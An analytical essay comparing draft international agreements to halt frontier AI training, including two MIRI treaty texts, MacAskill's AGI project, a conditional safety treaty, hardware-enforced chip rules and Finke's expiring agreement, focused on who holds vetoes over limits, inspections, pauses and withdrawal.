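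The Board also has little power to act on its findings. It can report a state to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. The Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran in December 2006, fifteen months after the Board's finding. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran the day after the Board's vote, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

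Governments have accepted majority voting on whether a state broke the rules more readily than on how to punish it. In 1946, for example, Molotov gave up the veto over inspectors' daily work. A pause agreement could similarly let a simple majority decide that a training run had broken the limit and publish the evidence, even if the great powers kept a veto over the response. The state responsible could not block publication, and other governments could use the finding to justify cutting off its chips, though the finding itself would not stop the run.

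## How do the draft agreements on AI share out vetoes?

Draft AI agreements differ on whether the United States and China should each have a veto, and over which decisions. The clearest contrast is between two texts linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. The texts share much of their wording, but one sets up a council of fifteen states that decides mostly by majority, while the other sets up a council of two states that must agree.

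### One treaty, two councils

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published the two-member version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

Both draft agreements ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a chip performs). The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that to train its V3 model, which was near the frontier in 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need permission, and smaller ones do not. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10^22 FLOP in roughly a week.

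The main ban begins when the treaty takes effect, so neither council has to vote to start it, and it has no expiry date. The councils vote on tightening or loosening the ban, making exceptions and dealing with suspected cheats.

| Decision | Fifteen-seat council | Two-member council |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an emergency limit beyond 30 days | A majority of members voting | Both states |
| Permit a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The agency's approval, or its silence for 30 days | Written approval from both states' inspectors |
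| Permit an exception above 10^24 FLOP | Two-thirds of the council | The technical body, unless either state objects |
| Inspect a suspected site | A majority of the council | Both states |
| Amend the treaty | Every party | Both states |
| Withdraw | 12 months' notice | 12 months' notice |

The fifteen-seat council reserves five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council but gives them no veto. The other ten members serve two-year terms. If all fifteen vote, eight can keep an emergency limit that both the United States and China oppose. But the council needs ten members present to decide anything, so six can let an emergency limit lapse by staying away, whereas voting it down would take eight.

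Eight votes could also loosen the halt. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats the 10^24 ceiling as a technical detail that the council can change by majority if the agency's director-general proposes it. Changing the treaty's purpose or voting rules takes an amendment, which any party can reject. If the treaty had as many parties as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 191 states would hold that veto. A simple majority could therefore make the ban less effective without changing the wording that unanimity protects. The director-general is some protection against this, because appointing or removing one takes two-thirds of the council.

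Yudkowsky and Soares say they are not policymakers or experts in international law, and they offer their draft only as an illustration. The precedents they cite include the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention and the one that inspects nuclear sites, neither of which gives great powers a veto.

In the two-member version, other states can join the treaty, attend some council debates by invitation and suggest amendments, but they have no vote. The council may admit more members later, though MIRI's *Summary* describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" just the United States and China. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement will be more flexible if fewer states have to approve a change, and that requiring consensus will protect the limits from short-term pressure to relax them.

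These two arguments conflict. A two-member council is flexible only when its members agree, and the United States and China may be further apart than any other pair. In the earlier five-member example, giving vetoes to only the two outermost members had the same effect as requiring unanimity. Leaving out the states in between would save negotiating time but would not make the United States and China more likely to agree.

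### Three cases under the two-member rules

If researchers find a training method that needs only a third of the computing power, the director-general can immediately lower the ceiling from 10^24 to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The lower ceiling lapses after 30 days unless both states approve it. The draft leaves unclear whether it would last even that long, because one clause keeps emergency changes in force for 30 days, while another lets either state veto any decision by the technical body.

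Suppose a hospital group in a third country wants to train a medical model with 10^23 FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes, and the article on training does not limit their reasons. A complaint from the hospital's government goes to the council, where the state that refused has a veto. A refusal could easily lead to retaliation against the other state's projects.

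In the third case, the technical body sees worrying behaviour in several models during training and orders a pause on all runs of that kind. Either state can cancel the order, and the runs resume.

One state can therefore stop a single run, and one state can end a pause. A state that wanted the pause to continue could not stop the resumed runs, but its inspectors could refuse every new run above 10^22 FLOP. When an emergency ceiling lapsed, they could also refuse each run between that ceiling and the old, higher one. A single state could thus prevent nearly all new training runs above 10^22 FLOP from starting in any member country, indefinitely.

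Neither state can lift the main ban alone, because both must agree to raise the ceiling. Cancelling a pause order restores only what the treaty already allowed. To train above 10^24 FLOP, a state would need the other's consent or have to leave or break the treaty.

The 30-day lapse matters most for rules that do not depend on inspectors' approval. The director-general can also widen the ban on research or reduce the number of chips a site may hold without monitoring. If one of these changes lapses, the state that supported it has no further approval to withhold. If a wider research ban lapsed, monitored runs still could not use the new methods, because they may use only techniques on an approved list, but researchers could develop those methods on smaller machines.

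### When a council member is the suspect

Both members of the council, the United States and China, must agree before inspectors can visit an undeclared site. Each can therefore block an inspection of its own territory, and each can also block a finding that it broke the rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as its model, but under that convention the accused state has no vote and inspections go ahead by default.

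Scher and colleagues rely instead on the two states watching each other. Each would run its own verification effort, using satellites and intelligence agencies, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. They think neither government would trust an assessment it had not made itself. Relying on mutual monitoring is plausible for large data centres, which are hard to hide, but much less so for a small team working on new algorithms.

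Both MIRI texts also allow "protective actions". If a state has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, it may sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities as a last resort, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. The council reviews the attack afterwards. In the two-member version, the United States would therefore need China's consent to inspect a suspected Chinese site but not to attack it, and a council member that attacked could veto a finding against itself.

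The justification for this clause is that states would act in self-defence anyway, and that explicit rules make the threat clearer and harder to abuse. But the voting rule weakens the safeguard against abuse, although a majority of the fifteen-seat council could still declare an attack unjustified. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article XI Dispute Resolution* would also let the council pass its recommendations to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes that they lack in the AI body.

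### A project with an American majority

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a body that would itself develop AGI, which he defines as AI able to do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would stop frontier training outside the project, which would amount to a halt for everyone else. The appendix sets the limit for outside training at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit.

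The United States would hold 52% of the shares. Eight other founders (Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea) would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Companies could buy only non-voting shares.

Most decisions would need a simple majority of the votes, which the United States would hold by itself. This would include decisions to pause the project's own training, which are not on the list of exceptions. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could veto these because the others could not reach two-thirds of the votes without it. Any four founders could also block them.

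The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix leaves out the founders' test. The nine founders together have 67% of the votes, just above two-thirds. But if nobody had yet bought the last 23%, or only companies had, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes in existence, or 67.5%. Without the founders' test, it could then make even the major decisions alone, unless the rules counted the missing votes in the total.

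The other founders would rely mainly on physical safeguards, meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once AGI exists. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. The finished models would also be encrypted, with the pieces spread among the founders so that six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock them.

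If each founder could use the switches independently, any one of the nine governments could start a halt. With the 5% false-alarm rate from the earlier voting example, there is a 37% chance that at least one would shut down a safe system. The proposal does not specify who could switch the data centres back on, which may matter more than who can switch them off.

MacAskill argues that Washington is unlikely to accept a version without an American majority, and that the majority would make decisions faster. Otherwise, he expects the United States to dominate without any foreign check. He takes much of the structure from Intelsat and makes it temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent rules within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But by then the United States might have little reason to give up its advantage. He calls his support for the plan tentative and expects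 many of the details to be wrong.

### Leaving the decision to safety institutes

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield and colleagues, recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would include at least the United States and China. National AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, would set a computing threshold and evaluate models above it during training. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to pause its development. The Existential Risk Observatory, the nonprofit behind the plan, had earlier argued in TIME that the institutes should decide when AI was too close to escaping human control.

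Ministers might accept a finding from their own experts more readily than a vote by their rivals. But the recommendation does not specify what happens if the institutes disagree, and its wording is ambiguous. The institutes should be "convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests that one doubtful institute could stop the model. But governments must act only if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable, so one institute that is confident in the model could perhaps let it continue.

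Secrecy could give each country the main say over its own models. Scholefield and colleagues note that, because of security clearances, an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. Other institutes would then have to accept its results. The American institute, whose staff the US government appoints and pays, would then largely decide whether to halt American models. China has no single official institute. Researchers have identified five Chinese organisations that do similar work, so the Chinese government would have to choose which of them had a say.

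### Chips that need several states' keys

A voting rule could also be built into AI chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe chips with an extra tamper-resistant processor that enforces rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs. The chip accepts new rules only if enough states have signed them with secret digital keys.

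If seven states hold keys and new rules need five signatures, any three states can block a change. If some states hold more votes, one with enough votes can block a change alone, as the United States can at the IMF. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on having enough votes to block changes alone. Otherwise, the other states could agree on rules that slowed the chips or models a rival relied on.

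The effect of a refusal depends on what the chips do when their rules expire. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each set of rules might last three months, so that nobody can keep using an old version. If the chips lock until every state signs new rules, one state can shut down everyone's AI by not signing. To prevent this, a smaller group could be allowed to extend the old rules. For example, if five states hold keys, and new rules need all five signatures but an extension needs only three, one state can block a tighter limit, but it would take three refusals to lock the chips.

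One argument for keeping the stronger veto is that AI development could affect everyone, so perhaps it should need continuing consent from every major state. Aarne and Petrie think the stronger veto would be most practical if it applied only to chips used for research. Chips that run finished AI systems, especially critical systems, could instead be subject to basic rules that prevent their use for research.

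The main danger is that one state learns to break the locks on its own chips and then refuses to sign updates for everyone else's. Its rivals would be held back while it moved ahead. A state might also sign a new limit in public and secretly extend the old rules for its own data centres. Partly for such reasons, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that used the chips only to check compliance would probably be more stable between rivals. If one side cheated, the other could respond at once.

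### How an agreement would end

The two MIRI texts have no end date. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends an agreement that expires after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it expire.

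Finke prefers this to letting the organisation decide, because states differ in how much they fear AI and would resist a panel they could not overrule. But the halt expires by default, so any party whose agreement is required can end it by refusing an extension. Finke assumes 33 states sign, the NATO countries and China. If each had an independent 95% chance of agreeing, all 33 would agree only 18% of the time. Finke suggests naming a smaller group whose agreement is enough. If only the United States and China had to agree, the chance would be 90%.

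Finke acknowledges that a known end date has other drawbacks. Companies could prepare to restart at full speed, and lobbyists would know when to press for an end. Under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships, any one signatory could end the agreement for everyone by giving two years' notice after a minimum period, and Japan gave notice in 1934.

Finke would also let a state withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its interests. The notice period is based on a scenario in which an outsider suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. Building a frontier data centre has so far taken at least about four months, so members would have time to respond. If no outsider could realistically catch up, Finke would leave the clause out.

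The MIRI texts require 12 months' notice and make the departing state give up or disable its large chip clusters first. In theory this would make leaving much harder, but a great power determined to leave could refuse to comply. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, and mention a stronger option in which the United States and China install switches in each other's data centres that could permanently disable the chips there. That would give each a veto over the other's exit, but either could also use the switches against the other in an unrelated crisis.

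### Who could defeat a halt without a formal veto?

The United States and China are de facto veto holders because they can train frontier models, but how much China's refusal matters depends on the length of the halt. Finke cites a 2026 estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States stopped alone for 90 days, China would probably still be behind. After about seven months, it could reach the level at which the Americans had stopped. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if both stopped, the next closest country would catch up in a couple of years.

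A three-month halt might need only the United States, a one-year halt would need China too, and a halt lasting several years would need almost every country with a serious AI industry. These durations are rough, because Chinese companies might slow down without American models to learn from, or speed up with better algorithms. American companies would object even to a short halt, because they would lose nearly half their lead.

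Control of chip supply is a different kind of power. MIRI notes that the American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and only ASML in the Netherlands supplies the machines TSMC needs. Memory chips are another bottleneck. According to Aarne and Petrie, no country has the whole supply chain for frontier chips within its borders.

These suppliers could help enforce a halt by cutting off a state that refused to join, or undermine the halt by selling to that state. But they control the supply of new chips, not the many already in data centres. Taiwan could defeat controls on new chips fairly quickly by refusing to let inspectors into its factories. A Dutch refusal would take longer to have an effect, since existing chipmaking machines would keep working. China also has its own chip designers, including Huawei, which limits what foreign suppliers can prevent.

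None of the drafts guarantees Taiwan a vote. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join, though Taiwan could buy shares later. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's position on nuclear technology, where it accepts international inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That might work, but Taiwan's government would be giving inspectors access to its most important industry under rules it had no part in making.

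Legislatures can also stop a government from joining. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 can block one. The 17 least populous states, with about 7% of the country's people, have enough senators to do so. In 1999 the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban by 51 votes to 48. The US would probably also need an ordinary law to stop companies from training models, as it did to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. China's legislature has to approve important treaties too, but the Communist Party controls it, so it is not a separate veto holder in practice.

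A president could avoid the Senate by making a political agreement instead of a treaty, as Barack Obama did with Iran in 2015, but the next president left that deal three years later. American presidents have also claimed the power to withdraw from treaties on their own, and George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that way in 2002. The American system could therefore make it hard for the country to join a halt and easy for it to leave, whatever the treaty's voting rule. The two-member draft would face a further objection in Washington because its council could amend the treaty without further ratification.

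### Comparing the drafts

The ratings below are judgments about the written rules. They assume that states comply, so they leave out the de facto vetoes.

| Draft | Stability | Decisiveness | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen-seat council | Low for the limits, which eight votes can change; very high for the treaty text | High, though six absent members can prevent a vote | Medium: a buyer needs several members, but some would be small and poor |
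| Two-member council | High: either state can block a higher or lower ceiling | Low, except for refusing runs and 30-day emergencies | High for blocking: winning over one government is enough |
| Forethought's AGI project | Low for ordinary decisions; high for major ones if the founders' test applies | High: the United States decides most matters alone | High: the government with the most votes also hosts the leading companies |
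| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Unclear without a rule for disagreements | Potentially high if one institute can act; low if all must agree | Medium: experts decide, but governments employ them |
| Chip rules that every state must sign | High if old rules can continue; otherwise the chips lock | Low for new rules | High: one state can block a change |
| Finke's exit terms | High for five years, then low | Low for agreeing how to relax the limits; the deadline forces a choice | High at expiry: one party can refuse to extend |

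The capture ratings for the two-member council and the AGI project are the most debatable. The United States and China are unlikely to sell their votes, but either might side with its own AI companies without being paid. The fifteen-seat council is better protected against this because most of its members would have no leading AI company to defend, but the United States and China would be less willing to obey it for the same reason.
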